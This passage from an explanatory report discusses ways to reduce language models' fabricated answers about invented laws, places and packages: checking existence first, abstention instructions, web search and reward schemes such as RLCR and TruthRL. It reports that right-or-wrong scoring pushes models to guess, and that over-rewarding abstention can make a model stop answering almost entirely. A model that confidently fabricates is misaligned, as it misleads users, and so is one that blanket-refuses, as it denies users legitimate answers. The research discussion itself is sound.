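A conditional reply such as "If the Act does what its name suggests" still sounds as though the Act exists, so it should begin with "I don't recognise this Act." Names can also mislead, as "Monetary Control" did, and legislators tend to choose titles that make a bill sound attractive, which would bias opinions based on titles towards approval. Users may remember the approval but forget the condition. For a famous law, a conditional reply would express unwarranted uncertainty, since the model can describe accurately what the law does.

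Even so, it seems an honest way to answer someone who wants a view on the principle. It is much less useful to someone who wants a fact, and hardly useful to a programmer who asks for an install command, because the command either works or doesn't. Training may also discourage it, because reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores.

### Asking about existence first

The remedy closest to a survey filter is to ask the model whether the thing exists before asking it anything else. Across Jung and Gonen's full set of invented names, six models explained the meaning of 33.4% but accepted only 16.2% as real when asked directly.

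If a developer lets a model answer only about things it has accepted as real, the model's fabrication rate can't be higher than the rate at which it accepts invented entities. For GPT-OSS 20B at low reasoning, fabricated places for invented terms would fall from 73% to at most 4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted 29% of the invented entities, would improve little. Jung and Gonen asked their questions separately and did not test the two steps together, so these figures are calculated upper bounds.

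The procedure adds a question each time, and it will block some real things that the model doesn't recognise. In surveys, filters suppress opinions on real issues about as strongly as on invented ones. This loss may matter less when a model is asked about facts, because it probably can't say much that is correct about a law whose existence it doubts. The question should be whether the thing exists rather than whether the model knows it, since Gemma 2 2B tended to claim that it knew even unfamiliar entities.

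### Instructions and web search

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to abstain. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, such an instruction stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering any question they should have declined, but they also declined 10% of the answerable ones. The test was small and the models are old. AA-Omniscience gives every model a similar instruction, and Claude Fable 5.1 still gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, on about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. An instruction can make a model more likely to decline, but it doesn't give the model any new information about the subject.

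Frequent refusals are less frustrating if they help the user find the answer elsewhere. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model suggests where to find reliable information. If asked about the Rural Ladder Safety Act, the model could say that it doesn't recognise the name and point to the official list of laws passed by Congress.

A model with web access can search for the entity, and unlike an instruction, a search changes *e*, the probability that the entity exists. How much it changes depends on how complete the records are. Suppose *e* starts at 0.2 and a legal database lists 99% of real laws and no invented ones. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the law exists falls to about 0.25%, and the model can fairly say there is no such law. If the entity is a village festival, and a search would find only 40% of real ones, finding nothing leaves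 a 13% chance that it exists, so the model should say only that it found no record.

Jung and Gonen add that searches in languages other than English may miss more real things, so finding nothing is weaker evidence there. Finding something isn't always reassuring either, since an attacker may have registered a package under a name that models often invent. Kalai and colleagues point out that a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When the search finds nothing, right-or-wrong marking still favours giving an answer over admitting that there isn't one.

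### Rewards for stated confidence and for abstaining

Developers can also change what reinforcement learning rewards. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Mehul Damani, Isha Puri and colleagues proposed in 2025, the model states a confidence *q* along with its answer. With *c* as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

For an answer with a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, so the reward favors honest confidence. A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.01 if it says 10% and −0.63 if it says 90%. The highest average reward is *p*², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues reported better calibration than with a reward for correctness alone, and no loss of accuracy.

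Since *p*² is never negative, RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain. Under RLCR, the best reply about the Rural Ladder Safety Act is still a date with a low confidence score. A developer can withhold answers below a confidence threshold, but the score combines *e* and *r*, so the user wouldn't learn whether the law's existence or only its date was in doubt.

The model could also state a probability that the thing exists, and the squared error of that probability could be subtracted in the same way. Training would then need both real and invented names, and the model would tend to learn how common invented names were in the training set. If half the names were invented, the model would give far too low a probability that the things ordinary users ask about exist.

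TruthRL, also from 2025, rewards abstention directly, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience uses the same scoring rule, which favors answering only above 50% confidence. The rule's advantage for invented names is clearest in GRPO, which compares each reply's reward with the group average. Suppose a model answers a question about an invented law eight times, making up a date six times and abstaining twice. If only correctness were rewarded, all eight replies would score 0 and the model would learn nothing. Under TruthRL the average is −0.75, so each abstention scores 0.75 above it and each made-up date 0.25 below.

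In 2026, Bottman and Oblomkov found that a model can stop answering almost entirely if the reward for abstaining is too high. *Abstain-R1*, from the same year, discourages empty refusals by withholding most of the reward until the model identifies what is wrong with the question. Developers could also follow Kalai and colleagues by stating a confidence threshold in each training question and varying it across questions, so that the model learns to adjust its caution to the stakes.

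None of these rewards can reinforce a reply that the model never produces. A model that no longer produces "I don't recognise that law" needs supervised examples of that reply, or an instruction that prompts it, before a reward can make it more common.
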